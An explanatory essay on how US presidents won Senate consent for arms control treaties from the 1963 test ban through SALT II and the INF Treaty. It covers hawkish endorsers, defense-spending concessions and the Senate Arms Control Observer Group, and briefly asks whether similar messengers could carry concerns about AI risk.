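# Hawkish messengers and bipartisan support for US arms control, and whether AI risk could be carried the same way

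## How the United States approves arms agreements, and who counts as a hawk

Arms control agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, ban certain nuclear tests, keep weapons out of certain places, or limit how many weapons each side may hold. The first major agreement of the nuclear age was the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963. The most recent to win the Senate's approval was New START, in 2010. A treaty needs two-thirds of the Senate, which in practice has meant votes from both parties. Presidents often got those votes with the help of hawks, who are politicians, military officers and officials known for favoring military strength and distrusting adversaries. These hawks vouched for an agreement to their colleagues and sometimes asked for new weapons programs in return. More recently, former security officials and legislators of both parties have begun to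 warn about the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. It is an open question whether they could win support for limits on AI as hawks did for limits on missiles.

### From signature to consent

A treaty the president has signed binds the United States only if two-thirds of the senators present and voting consent to it, as Article II of the Constitution requires. If all 100 senators vote, that is 67, so 34 can block a treaty, as *The Battle to Obtain U.S. Ratification of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Krepon, Smithson and Parachini, 1997) points out. Neither party has held 67 seats since the mid-1960s.

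According to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026), the president submits a treaty to the Senate, which refers it to the Committee on Foreign Relations. The committee can report it back favorably, unfavorably or without a recommendation, or it can do nothing. Unlike a bill, a treaty that is still pending does not lapse when a Congress ends. It stays available until the Senate disposes of it or sends it back to the president. President Nixon signed a treaty on underground nuclear explosions in 1974 and President Ford signed another in 1976, but the Senate did not vote on either until 1990.

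On the floor, senators may amend the text of the treaty, though they often agree to skip that stage and go straight to the resolution of ratification, the document by which they give consent. They may attach reservations, understandings and other conditions to the resolution, each by a simple majority, but the final vote on the resolution requires two-thirds. If it passes, the president completes the ratification.

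These two thresholds give skeptics considerable leverage. Fifty-one senators can add a condition, and thirty-four can withhold consent until the Senate adds it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Modifying Arms Control Agreements, and More from CRS* reports a 2015 Congressional Research Service finding that the Senate had never made its consent to an arms control treaty depend on changing the treaty's terms. In most cases, its conditions affected only American activities, programs and policies. The bargaining over a treaty therefore continues largely in Washington, over American budgets, after negotiations with Moscow have finished.

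A few determined senators can also delay a treaty by holding up its debate. The Senate normally needs unanimous consent to schedule one, and opponents withheld theirs for the Chemical Weapons Convention, a ban on poison gas that the Senate approved in 1997. Krepon and colleagues wrote that this in effect raised the number of senators needed to end the delay from sixty to a hundred. They contrasted the episode with 1963, when the Senate consented to the test ban within seven weeks of receiving it, although the chairman of the Armed Services Committee had grave reservations.

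The president can also conclude an executive agreement, which does not go to the Senate for advice and consent, according to the National Archives' *Locating Information on Historical Treaties in U.S. Senate Records*. *The Ratification Premium*, a 2018 study of treaty votes by the political scientists Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, notes that such an agreement may still need legislative majorities before the government can carry it out. The Interim Agreement of 1972, usually known as SALT I, froze the number of missile launchers. It went to both houses, and the House passed it by 329 to 7.

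Congress can also act by ordinary statute, which needs no foreign signature. On November 25, 1991, the Senate consented to a treaty limiting conventional forces in Europe. The same day, it voted 86 to 8 to let the Defense Department use its resources to destroy Soviet nuclear and other weapons, according to Voteview's archive of congressional roll calls (*Key Vote 102nd Congress > Senate > Vote 274*, 1991). The second measure, which began the Nunn-Lugar program, was an amendment to a bill and needed only a majority.

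### The committees and the Joint Chiefs

Only the Foreign Relations Committee writes the resolution of ratification. The Council for a Livable World, an arms control advocacy group, explains that the Armed Services and Intelligence committees often hold hearings and may send Foreign Relations their views, but do not consider the resolution.

Armed Services has a minor formal role, but its members matter more than that suggests because they specialize in defense and most of their colleagues do not. A senator who lacks the time or background to judge whether inspectors could detect a hidden missile will look to someone who can. Kreps and colleagues cite research which found that members of the Armed Services committees in both chambers were significantly more hawkish than other legislators, so the people best placed to reassure the Senate are often hard to satisfy. They can also publicize their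 own views. Time reported that as the floor debate on the 1963 test ban opened, with eight senators present, an Armed Services subcommittee was handing out its own 25-page report.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the senior officers of the armed services and the president's principal military advisers, have no vote on ratification. But senators pay attention to their views, and most presidents have had to work to keep the support of skeptical chiefs. Kreps and colleagues judge the chiefs' backing necessary for ratification but not always sufficient. One reason to discount their backing is that presidents can often appoint chiefs who agree with them.

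Two Senate votes in the 1990s support the second half of that judgment. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs and many retired senior officers supported the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the chairmen of the Senate Foreign Relations, Armed Services and Intelligence committees all voted against it. Two years later, according to the Arms Control Association, current and former chairmen of the Joint Chiefs joined President Clinton at a White House rally for the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, but the Senate rejected the treaty a week after the rally.

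### Hawks, doves and hawkish messengers

A dove, the opposite of a hawk, is a politician or official known for favoring negotiation and a lower military effort. According to Kreps and colleagues, hawks will give up more consumption at home to do better against foreign adversaries, while doves put domestic needs first.

"Hawk" and "dove" describe a reputation that a person must have before the vote in question. If an observer called every senator who opposed a treaty a hawk and every supporter a dove, no hawk could ever support a treaty. Leaders act against type when they back a policy opposite to the one their reputation would predict. If they did so regularly, they would soon lose that reputation.

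Party is at best a rough guide to who is a hawk. Democrats have historically supported arms control more than Republicans have, but Richard Russell of Georgia, the Armed Services chairman who had grave reservations about the 1963 test ban treaty, was a Democrat. A senator may also oppose a treaty only to deny the other party's president a success. Kreps and colleagues concede that this motive is hard to distinguish from hawkishness because both can lead to the same behavior. This makes it hard to infer hawks' influence from roll-call votes alone.

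A hawkish messenger is a person with a hawk's reputation, or with defense credentials, who speaks for a cooperative or restraining policy. Accounts of how a treaty passed often run the messenger together with two other things, the framing and the bargain. All three were present in 2010, when the Senate took up New START:

- The messengers included a retired admiral, "Fox" Fallon, who called ratification "a no-brainer," and Brent Scowcroft, a general and the first President Bush's national security adviser, who found the fight over the treaty baffling. Krepon, in *Senate Irreconcilables and New START*, collected their remarks.
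- The framing was the case that supporters made, whoever made it. President Obama called the treaty a national security imperative, according to MPR News' *Senate ratifies nuke pact, delivering win to Obama* (2010). Security framing of this kind presents a policy as protection against a threat, where a supporter might have appealed to peace or morality. A dove can use it as easily as a hawk.
- The bargain was what skeptics got in return. The resolution of ratification, printed in the Congressional Record's *Treaty with Russia on Measures for Further Reduction and Limitation* (2010), obliged the president to certify that he intended to modernize or replace the country's nuclear bombers, land-based missiles and submarines. A Senate staffer told Arms Control Today after that autumn's elections that "the price for New START just went up."

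When all three are present and a treaty passes, we cannot tell from the vote alone which of them caused it to pass. A general's endorsement might have changed minds, or it might have made a yes vote politically safer for senators whom a weapons program had already satisfied.

In research on this bargain, an endorser is an informed legislator or former official whose support less informed colleagues take as a sign that an agreement is safe. The pivotal senator, who is often not the endorser, is the one whose vote brings the treaty to two-thirds. A side payment is a concession, usually more defense spending, that the president makes in exchange for an endorsement or a vote.

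The audience for all this is mainly other senators. In a December 2010 Pew survey cited by Kreps and colleagues, a majority of Americans favored New START, but 52% had heard only a little about it and 31% nothing at all. In 1997, twenty-six senators voted against the Chemical Weapons Convention even though 84% of respondents in a poll of 1,000 adults that year supported it.

### The record from 1963 to 2010

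Kreps and colleagues compiled the votes on every major arms control agreement between Washington and Moscow since 1945. Most of their figures match the Senate's records, but they date the votes on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the European conventional forces treaty and START I to 1970, 1992 and 1994, when those treaties took effect, rather than to the earlier years when the Senate voted. For example, Nixon gave the date of the Senate's consent to the Non-Proliferation Treaty as March 13, 1969, in his *Statement on Signing the Instrument of Ratification of the Treaty*.

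The Senate voted on START I on October 1, 1992 (U.S. Senate, *Roll Call Vote 102nd Congress*, 1992), while George H. W. Bush, a Republican, was still president. Bush welcomed the vote that day in his *Statement on Senate Ratification of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty* (1992). Kreps and colleagues mistakenly mark START I as a Republican president's treaty that came to a vote under a Democrat.

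They also list SORT, the short Moscow Treaty on strategic warheads, at 94–0 in 2002, where the U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 108th Congress* (2003) has 95–0 on March 6, 2003. And they give New START the support of 90% of Democrats and 32% of Republicans. By the count in ProPublica's *Senate Vote 298*, Democrats backed it 56–0 and Republicans opposed it 26–13, which makes 100% and 33%. With those corrections the record looks like this:

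| Agreement | Signed | Signing president's party | Senate vote | Democrats in favor | Republicans in favor | Source for the tally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | 1963 | D | 80–19 (1963) | 83% | 76% | Voteview |
| Outer Space Treaty | 1967 | D | 88–0 (1967) | 100% | 100% | Kreps and colleagues |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1968 | D | 83–15 (1969)* | 88% | 80% | Voteview |
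| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | 1972 | R | 88–2 (1972) | 98% | 98% | Kreps and colleagues |
| Interim Agreement (SALT I) | 1972 | R | 88–2 (1972) | 96% | 100% | Kreps and colleagues |
| Threshold Test Ban Treaty | 1974 | R | 98–0 (1990) | 100% | 100% | Kreps and colleagues |
| Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty | 1976 | R | 98–0 (1990) | 100% | 100% | Voteview |
| SALT II | 1979 | D | No vote; withdrawn 1980 | – | – | Kreps and colleagues |
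| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | 1987 | R | 93–5 (1988) | 98% | 91% | Kreps and colleagues |
| Conventional Armed Forces in Europe Treaty | 1990 | R | 90–4 (1991) | 100% | 90% | Voteview |
| START I | 1991 | R | 93–6 (1992) | 98% | 88% | U.S. Senate |
| START II | 1993 | R | 87–4 (1996)* | 100% | 91% | Voteview |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty | 1996 | D | 48–51 (1999) | 100% | 7% | Voteview |
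| SORT (Moscow Treaty) | 2002 | R | 95–0 (2003) | 100% | 100% | U.S. Senate |
| New START | 2010 | D | 71–26 (2010) | 100% | 33% | Congressional Record |

*\* A president of the other party was in office at the vote. Party shares count only senators who voted; except for New START, they are the figures of Kreps and colleagues.*

Republican presidents signed nine of the fifteen agreements, and all nine passed with no more than six votes against each. Democratic presidents signed the other six, with much more varied results. The Outer Space Treaty passed without a dissenting vote, a sizable minority opposed the test ban of 1963 and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and SALT II never reached a vote in the full Senate. The Senate rejected the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1999, when only four Republicans voted for it, according to the USIS Washington File's *Senate Rejects Comprehensive Test Ban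 Treaty* (1999), a government news report. Thirteen Republicans voted for New START, which would have failed if seven supporters had switched sides.

Nearly all of this variation comes from Republicans. Support among Democratic senators never fell below 83%, whoever was president, while Republican support ranged from 7% to 100%. That is why people looking for persuasive messengers have so often looked for those whom Republicans trust on defense.

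Fifteen agreements are a small sample, and they differ in what they required of the United States. The two lowest Republican votes also came late, after the parties had moved apart, so timing might explain them as well as the president does. SORT is evidence against that, because it came between the two and every Republican who voted supported it. The president in office at the vote may also matter, but the evidence is mixed. The Senate voted on two agreements from the Reagan and Bush years while Clinton was president. START II won 91% of Republicans in 1996. The next year, 29 Republicans voted for the Chemical Weapons Convention and 26 against, by ProPublica's count. The convention is not in the table because it was not specifically with Moscow.

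The vote tallies also don't show what presidents conceded to win approval. Kreps and colleagues find no significant difference between Democratic and Republican presidents in how often their treaties were approved. They argue that dovish presidents can get treaties approved but have to make larger concessions to hawks. If they are right, a hawk's endorsement was valuable to presidents, and it should be possible to explain why colleagues believed it, what presidents gave in return, and why it moved so few Republicans in 1999 and 2010. The prospects for hawkish messengers on AI depend on those answers, and on whether AI has something like a treaty to endorse, an audience that defers to defense experts, and concessions that someone is able to offer.

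## From the test ban to SALT II, 1963 to 1980: endorsements and their price

### The test ban and the Chiefs' safeguards

The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 barred its parties from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space or under water. President Kennedy had wanted to ban underground tests as well. Miller argues in *Politics over Promise* (1984) that Kennedy settled for less because he could not persuade the Joint Chiefs of Staff to support a complete ban and did not believe the Senate would approve one without their support. That is probably only part of the explanation, because the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, also refused the inspections that the Americans had long insisted on to catch hidden underground tests. He told the Western negotiators on July 15 that he would not allow even one (Kimball and Boese, *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 40*).

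The Chiefs were uneasy about the limited version as well. The Acronym Institute's *John F. Kennedy Library releases 1963 Presidential Recording* (2007) describes a tape of a White House meeting at which Kennedy discussed their opposition. In a secret statement of August 12, the Chiefs noted their concerns but supported ratification, according to a summary in the State Department Office of the Historian's *August 1963*. They wanted four safeguards in return:

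- a vigorous program of underground tests, which the treaty allowed
- strong weapons laboratories
- readiness to resume atmospheric tests quickly
- better means of detecting Soviet violations

Kennedy put these promises in writing. On September 9, as the Senate opened its debate, he agreed to send a letter describing American plans for nuclear weapons, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Senate Begins Debate*. The majority and minority leaders, Mike Mansfield and Everett Dirksen, had suggested it. Kennedy's *Letter to Senate Leaders Restating the Administration's Views* (1963) gave eight "unqualified and unequivocal assurances," including all four safeguards. He also promised that the treaty would not restrict a president's authority to use nuclear weapons in war, that it implied no recognition of East Germany, and that work on nuclear explosives for peaceful purposes would continue. Another assurance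 was that the United States would act if anyone used Cuba, where Soviet troops remained after the previous year's missile crisis, to get around the treaty.

Kennedy wrote that he was only restating what his officials had already told the committees. But hesitant senators now had a public pledge, addressed to the leaders of both parties, that they could cite to their constituents.

According to Kimball and Boese, Kennedy won the Chiefs' support by promising aggressive underground testing and more money for the laboratories. This was a major setback for anyone who hoped the treaty would slow weapons development, and underground tests continued for three more decades. The treaty greatly reduced fallout, but by ending the most visible tests it also eased public pressure for a complete ban.

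Henry "Scoop" Jackson, a Democrat from Washington State who sat on the Armed Services Committee, was among the senators who vouched for the treaty. He was slow to commit. In a 1963 broadcast whose transcript is at the Minnesota Historical Society, Senator John Pastore saw no risk to security, while Jackson said only that senators needed to get all the facts. Jackson eventually voted yes, and Kreps and colleagues call him a crucial endorser. But they do not show which senators followed him, and the treaty passed with fourteen votes to spare.

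Senators could also consult defense specialists other than Jackson. John Stennis of Mississippi had led months of hearings on the test ban, and Barry Goldwater of Arizona was a major general in the Air Force Reserve. Both voted against the treaty. In a speech preserved as the CIA's *The Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, a Republican senator said he might have quoted the two men as military authorities but, to be objective, had turned to the testimony of officials, scientists and officers who favored the treaty.

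Kennedy also had help from Dirksen, the Republican leader, who spoke for the treaty. In *The President's News Conference*, Kennedy (1963) praised Dirksen's and Mansfield's speeches as bipartisanship in the national interest. Kennedy made a security argument too, telling the Senate in his August message that the treaty would protect the United States better than unlimited testing by both sides. Jackson's endorsement came along with the Chiefs' support, the safeguards and the backing of both party leaders, so it is unclear how much his endorsement added.

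### Nixon courts the hawks, 1972

Nine years later, President Nixon was preparing to sign two agreements in Moscow. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty would limit each country to two sites for shooting down incoming missiles. Under the Interim Agreement, a five-year freeze, the Soviet Union would have more missile launchers than the United States. *The Aftermath of SALT*, a November 1972 article by Schneider, an aide to the conservative senator James Buckley, gives the limits on modern missile submarines as 62 for the Soviet Union and 44 for the United States. The United States was ahead in MIRVs, missiles that carry several warheads and can aim each at a different target. The agreement did not limit MIRVs or bombers.

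Nixon expected to win the vote. By January his administration had heard that no more than twenty senators would oppose an agreement, Kreps and colleagues report, but he wanted an overwhelming majority. He also worried about his own supporters. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on May 19, 1972 records his anger after Vice President Spiro Agnew came in with "the usual hawk line." Nixon told his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, that hawks already thought the country was too weak and now thought he would freeze it in an inferior position. He considered it "an awful weak case" to reply that the United States would fall further behind without an agreement.

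By late that afternoon, Kissinger had spoken to several hawkish senators himself. His report to Nixon is in the Office of the Historian's *Conversation Between President Nixon and his Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*. Jackson "went through the roof," mainly over the limits on missile defense. Admiral Thomas Moorer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, was with Kissinger, who explained how the limits had come about and showed Jackson what the military had recommended. Jackson then said he would not oppose the president. Kissinger had also won over Stennis, by then the chairman of the Armed Services Committee, and John Tower of Texas.

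Buckley and another conservative, Peter Dominick of Colorado, feared instead that once the United States had agreed to a freeze, Congress would refuse to pay for a new missile submarine, then called ULMS and later Trident. Kissinger reported that the senators thought the deal was good if the administration was pushing ahead with the submarine. Nixon said, "Oh, we'll insist on it."

The next day, Nixon dictated a plan to be carried out while he was in Moscow. In the White House's *Memorandum for Al Haig* (1972), he told Haig, Kissinger's deputy, to form a team with Moorer and the two top Pentagon officials and "pick off" influential conservatives one at a time. He named Goldwater, Tower, Dominick, Jackson and Edward Hébert, the chairman of the House Armed Services Committee. He also wanted Edward Teller, the physicist known for his work on the hydrogen bomb, to lobby for the agreement. The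 team was to reach the conservatives before the announcement from Moscow, while they could still change their minds without embarrassment.

Nixon also told the team to explain that he was not "being taken in" and that the military fully supported him. He thought the most convincing argument was that he would go ahead as fast as possible with ULMS, MIRVs, the B-1 bomber and any other new weapon that the agreement did not cover.

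Yet in the same memorandum, Nixon wrote that he needed the agreement because Congress would not fund a continued missile race. He assured hawks that the new weapons would come even though he shared much of Buckley and Dominick's pessimism about Congress.

The Chiefs and Defense Secretary Melvin Laird made the same demand at the last minute, and the administration agreed to invest in Trident and the B-1 and to raise other defense spending. Kreps and colleagues argue that Nixon gave up little by agreeing. He had asked for extra Trident money before he concluded the agreements, and Kissinger later wrote that the administration had been "determined to do" these things anyway. Republican conservatives also had little leverage because, as Haig wrote to Kissinger during the summit, "they have nowhere else to go."

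Nixon's larger concession may have been that he never seriously sought a ban on MIRVs. Miller writes that he and Kissinger did not pursue one partly because Laird and the Chiefs strongly opposed it, and winning their support would have required conceding too much in return. Kissinger instead blamed Soviet unwillingness. Gerard Smith, who led the American delegation, concluded with regret that Washington had not been willing to negotiate seriously. Both countries went on to fit multiple warheads to their missiles. By the end of the decade, American land-based missiles looked vulnerable to a surprise attack, which became one of the main arguments against the next treaty.

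### The Jackson amendment

Jackson had promised not to oppose the agreements, but he could still question them in public. The Armed Services Committee spent more than a month questioning the officials who had negotiated them. Schneider wrote with some relish that Laird and the head of the delegation could not agree on whether the Soviets might enlarge their missile silos by 15% or by 52%. Jackson had also used hearings this way with other specialists. A U.S. Senate transcript of one hearing shows the strategist William Van Cleave telling him that the American approach to arms control was politically naive compared with Moscow's.

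The result was an amendment to the resolution approving the Interim Agreement. In Schneider's summary, it had three provisions. The first stated that failure to reach a permanent agreement within five years could jeopardize the supreme interests of the United States. The second stated that the United States should not accept a lower limit than the Soviet Union on anything the permanent agreement covered. The third committed Congress to a vigorous program of weapons research and development.

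The American delegation had already formally told the Soviets much the same thing as Jackson's five-year warning on May 9, and Laird and the Chiefs also considered the agreements unsatisfactory unless certain conditions were met later, according to an analysis published by the National Institute for Public Policy (2022). This helps explain why Nixon could support the amendment. The Nixon Presidential Materials Staff's *Tape Subject Log* records that he discussed the Interim Agreement and the coming House-Senate conference with Jackson in the Oval Office on September 18. The resolution that Congress passed became law on September 30 as *Public Law 92-448* (1972).

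Partly to please hawks, Nixon also purged the small Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which had provided much of the negotiating team, though Kreps and colleagues point out that he was inclined to do that anyway. They find it remarkable that Jackson accepted a promise to correct the agreement later. It was a good deal for Nixon, because the demand for equality applied to a treaty that someone else might have to negotiate and defend.

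### Carter looks for an endorser

Jimmy Carter, who became president in January 1977, inherited a nearly complete SALT II from President Ford but set it aside to seek deeper cuts. The Soviets resisted. Miller cites their private complaint that their leader, Leonid Brezhnev, had "spilled political blood" to get the earlier terms accepted in Moscow.

Carter soon gained a reputation as a dove. In his inaugural address, he promised a step that year toward eliminating all nuclear weapons. Within days he asked the defense secretary, Harold Brown, to study a deep cut. He also reduced defense spending, then cancelled the B-1, one of the weapons Nixon had promised the hawks in 1972. Cyrus Vance, Carter's secretary of state, called the cancellation "politically costly" because people took it as evidence that the president was soft on defense and was disarming without getting anything in return. Carter's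 treaty to return the Panama Canal to Panama strengthened that impression.

Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II in Vienna on June 18, 1979. It limited each country to 2,400 missile launchers and bombers, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*. On the simplest reading of the Jackson amendment, this was the equality Congress had asked for. Jackson still objected, because the Soviet Union kept its largest missiles, which could carry far more than any American missile, so equal numbers of launchers did not mean equal numbers of potential warheads. His objection had military merit, but Carter also learned from it that meeting a hawk's stated condition did not guarantee the hawk's support.

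Two days after the 1978 midterm elections, Madeleine Albright, who handled congressional relations for the National Security Council, calculated that to get the votes it needed, the administration had to keep all its existing supporters and win over 20 of 24 undecided senators.

The Joint Chiefs were relatively easy to persuade. Kreps and colleagues quote an anonymous Pentagon official who attributed their support to "a silent bargaining process" over stronger defenses. Miller reports that Carter admitted in his memoirs that he had to keep the military satisfied with the American negotiating position because the treaty would be hard to ratify. Miller thinks the Chiefs usually support a finished agreement because they have already protected their interests while the administration was deciding what to propose. A skeptical senator therefore had reason to want another opinion.

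Carter first hoped to get an endorsement from Jackson. The administration had allowed Edward Rowny, an Army general and Jackson's protégé, to represent the Joint Chiefs on the negotiating team. If this was meant to give Jackson confidence in the talks, it failed. Rowny resigned on the eve of the signing, and Jackson compared SALT II to the appeasement of Hitler at Munich.

Howard Baker of Tennessee, the Republican leader in the Senate, seemed a better prospect because he had helped Carter with the Panama Canal treaties. But he wanted to run for president in 1980. A White House memo from May 1979 predicted that Baker would look for a way to support the treaty while making the administration pay "a huge and well-publicized price." He announced his opposition on June 27, nine days after the signing.

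This left Sam Nunn, a Georgia Democrat on the Armed Services Committee. In January, White House aides had told Carter that Nunn might be one of the few senators able to "effectively counter Jackson." He was known as an arms control expert and a conservative, although Kreps and colleagues place him slightly to the left of the pivotal senator on a standard measure of voting records. Other senators were likely to follow him. Lawton Chiles of Florida told a reporter that SALT was so complicated that "it hurts your head," and that busy senators looked around for somebody they could trust.

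### Nunn's price

Nunn had some doubts about verification, but his main concern was defense spending, which he thought Carter had neglected. As hearings began in July, he announced that he would support the treaty only in return for a substantial increase. Carter resisted publicly on July 27. On August 2, Nunn and two colleagues wrote to ask for growth of "at least 4 to 5 percent" after inflation, compared with the 3 percent Carter had requested.

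The difference between these figures was small compared with the defense budget, but Carter found it hard to close. Unlike Nixon, he did not want the extra spending, and the Pentagon itself had asked for less. Inflation was high, and his aides worried that he would appear to be buying votes. A spending increase large enough to satisfy Nunn might also have lost him supporters among the doves. In March, Senators George McGovern, Mark Hatfield and William Proxmire had urged him not to violate the spirit of SALT by building up weapons that the treaty did not cover.

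Kreps and colleagues found no sign that the Soviets objected to the increases Carter offered, even though these would offset some of the treaty's effect on American military strength.

Carter moved slowly toward Nunn's figure. He conceded part of the increase in early October and announced growth of about 4% on December 12. He later said that Nunn had used the treaty "in a legitimate fashion" and that he himself had not particularly objected. Nunn was still dissatisfied, and on December 17 he and eighteen other senators wrote to Carter about "the ongoing slippage in America's comparative military position." But Nunn had also voted against releasing a committee report hostile to the treaty, and observers thought he was leaning toward voting for it. Kreps and colleagues based much of their argument about dovish presidents on this bargain.

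### The hawks against SALT II

Jackson wrote that report, which the Armed Services Committee issued in December. It condemned the treaty. The reputation for toughness that had helped reassure senators about an agreement with Moscow in 1963 made his opposition hard to dismiss in 1979. He could also say that he had supported arms control before.

Paul Nitze was at least as difficult to answer. He had directed policy planning at the State Department under President Truman, had later been secretary of the Navy and deputy secretary of defense, and had helped negotiate SALT I. When he testified against SALT II, the administration could not plausibly say that he knew too little about missiles or had never tried to negotiate with the Soviets.

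Nitze was a leading figure in the Committee on the Present Danger, a private group that former officials and other public figures revived in 1976 to warn of Soviet military power. Its founders included prominent Democrats such as Eugene Rostow, who had served under President Johnson. Carter therefore faced an organized opposition with experience in government and members from both parties. Presidents looked for the same qualities in people who would speak for a treaty.

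The opponents' central argument was about the Soviets' large missiles. Nitze feared that part of the Soviet force could destroy most American land-based missiles in a first strike, and that a president might then hesitate to retaliate because the rest of the Soviet force would threaten American cities. Supporters answered that enough submarines and bombers would survive to make such an attack suicidal. Miller, writing a few years later, took the vulnerability of the land-based missiles seriously but agreed that enough of both arsenals would survive for deterrence to hold.

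The two sides started from different beliefs about Moscow, so more facts about missiles could not settle this disagreement. *SALT II*, from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, contrasted their assumptions. Supporters assumed that the two arsenals were essentially equal, so that small differences in their parts did not matter, and that cooperation on arms would improve relations elsewhere. Opponents assumed that the Soviets had joined the talks for their own purposes and that American forces were becoming inferior, so that even small differences might matter. A senator who followed Chiles's advice and looked for someone to trust could find a knowledgeable hawk for either view, so by 1979 a hawk's endorsement could do little more for Carter than offset another hawk's opposition.

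### Cuba, Afghanistan and the vote that never came

In August 1979, it became public that US officials were debating whether a Soviet brigade in Cuba was there for combat. The brigade had been there since about the time of the missile crisis. It had no direct bearing on SALT II, but senators could ask how well American intelligence would count missiles in Siberia if it had overlooked or misunderstood a brigade so close to Florida. In his 1991 history of the SALT II debate, the political scientist Dan Caldwell concluded that the affair slowed the treaty's momentum, weakened confidence in Carter and delayed the hearings.

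The treaty survived this. After Nunn opened the way to a bargain, one conservative opponent had told the *Washington Post* that he could "smell ratification." In November, just after Iranian militants took American diplomats hostage in Tehran, the Foreign Relations Committee approved the treaty by 9 to 6, short of the two-thirds majority Carter would need in the full Senate.

Then, in late December, the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. For years, many conservatives and Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, had argued that Washington should make arms control depend on Soviet restraint abroad. After the invasion, few senators wanted to defend an agreement that required any trust in Moscow, and a larger defense budget could not restore that trust. Carter withdrew the treaty from consideration.

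Caldwell believed that the Senate would have approved SALT II if it had voted in "middle to late August." Kreps and colleagues quote this judgment to support their view that Carter came close. The treaty's chances were plausibly better then than at any later time, since the hostage crisis and the invasion were still to come and the Cuban affair was only beginning. But an August vote would have been hard to arrange. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee was still holding hearings on August 2, according to the transcript in its publication *The SALT II Treaty* (1979), and did not report the treaty until November.

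The bargaining is also a problem for Caldwell's view. Carter had just rejected Nunn's demand in August, and he did not meet even the lower end of it until December. If the treaty could have passed in August, it could have passed without Carter meeting that demand, and Nunn's endorsement was less important than Kreps and colleagues suggest. If Nunn was indispensable, passage in August would have required Carter to give way months earlier than he did. Baker and Jackson had already declared against the treaty, and Miller thought it had never aroused much enthusiasm in the Senate or among the public. Caldwell may still be right, but the evidence better supports a weaker claim, that a quicker settlement with Nunn would have given Carter a reasonable chance.

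The hawks kept much of what they had asked for. Carter had announced the larger defense budget before he had the votes for SALT II, and military spending continued to rise after he gave up on the treaty. Ronald Reagan belonged to the Committee on the Present Danger and campaigned against the treaty in 1980, but as president he agreed to observe its limits as long as the Soviets did. The United States did not renounce that commitment until 1986.

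## The Senate Arms Control Observer Group and the Reagan treaties, from 1985

At the start of 1985, the Senate had still not consented to three arms treaties that presidents had signed with Moscow in the 1970s. To help the next treaty win consent, senators unanimously approved a resolution on January 3, the opening day of a new Congress, to have some of their members observe arms talks. The Republican majority leader, Bob Dole of Kansas, and the Democratic minority leader, Robert Byrd of West Virginia, proposed the resolution and chose the senators who formed the Senate Arms Control Observer Group.

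Byrd argued that the Foreign Relations Committee became expert on a treaty while other senators began to understand it only after the negotiations, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Evolution of the Senate Arms Control Observer Group*. Lawton Chiles had been in roughly that position with SALT II. Through the Observer Group, about a dozen senators from both parties would know the subject before there was a text to vote on. Sam Nunn said the Senate had mostly attended to the "consent half" of its constitutional duty and should also fulfill "the advice half."

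President Reagan endorsed the idea. His secretary of state, George Shultz, wrote to Dole and Byrd that he expected the group to promote unity on arms control.

### Who belonged and what they did

Senator Bob Dole's *Dole, Byrd Select Senate Observers for Arms Talks With Soviets* (1985) named ten members:

- Republicans: Ted Stevens of Alaska (chairman), Barry Goldwater of Arizona, Richard Lugar of Indiana, Don Nickles of Oklahoma and Malcolm Wallop of Wyoming
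- Democrats: Sam Nunn of Georgia (co-chairman), Albert Gore of Tennessee, Edward Kennedy of Massachusetts, Daniel Patrick Moynihan of New York and Claiborne Pell of Rhode Island

Dole and Byrd belonged ex officio. The Federation of American Scientists lists John Warner of Virginia in Goldwater's place, so Warner may have taken over the seat early on. Goldwater chaired the Armed Services Committee, where Nunn was the senior Democrat and Kennedy also sat. Lugar chaired Foreign Relations, where Pell was the senior Democrat. Stevens was on Appropriations. Goldwater had voted against the 1963 test ban and Kennedy had campaigned for a nuclear freeze, so any treaty that satisfied both men was likely to pass easily.

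The observers took turns joining the official American delegation but did not negotiate. In Geneva they questioned the American negotiators, gave their views in confidence and met Soviet delegates informally. In Washington, officials briefed senators and their staff behind closed doors, and some staff members could read classified papers. The group also had to report to the Senate on the talks' progress. Byrd hoped that negotiators would benefit from hearing senators' reactions before making final decisions.

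The observer group first went to Geneva in March 1985 for the opening of talks on nuclear and space weapons. Reagan had chosen negotiators whom hawks could trust. A member of the US delegation recalled in The Foreign Service Journal (2012) that it had no doves, "just variations of hawkish plumage." Max Kampelman headed the delegation, and John Tower led one of its three negotiating groups, according to a statement at the Reagan Library (1985). Tower, a Texas Republican, had chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee.

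Six or more senators usually visited during each round of talks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senators Expect Summit in '86, Possibly in California* (1986). Only three came in May 1986, and Stevens attributed this to election campaigns at home. They met both delegations and told reporters of "very slow" progress on medium-range missiles and none on long-range ones. Stevens complained that they could not tell "who is calling the tune" in Moscow on arms control. He expected no progress until the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, had people around him who were interested in agreements.

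The delegation member's memoir suggests that regular attention from a few senators mattered more than occasional visits. He and his colleagues kept a core group of senators informed because they remembered earlier treaties that had failed in the Senate. Casual engagement worked poorly because the talks often seemed to be making no progress until the last stage.

### The INF Treaty reaches the Senate

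On December 8, 1987, Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in Washington. It required both countries to destroy their ground-launched missiles with ranges between about 300 and 3,400 miles. Time put the numbers at 1,752 Soviet missiles and 867 American ones. The treaty also allowed up to twenty short-notice inspections a year at first, and each country could station inspectors at one of the other's missile plants.

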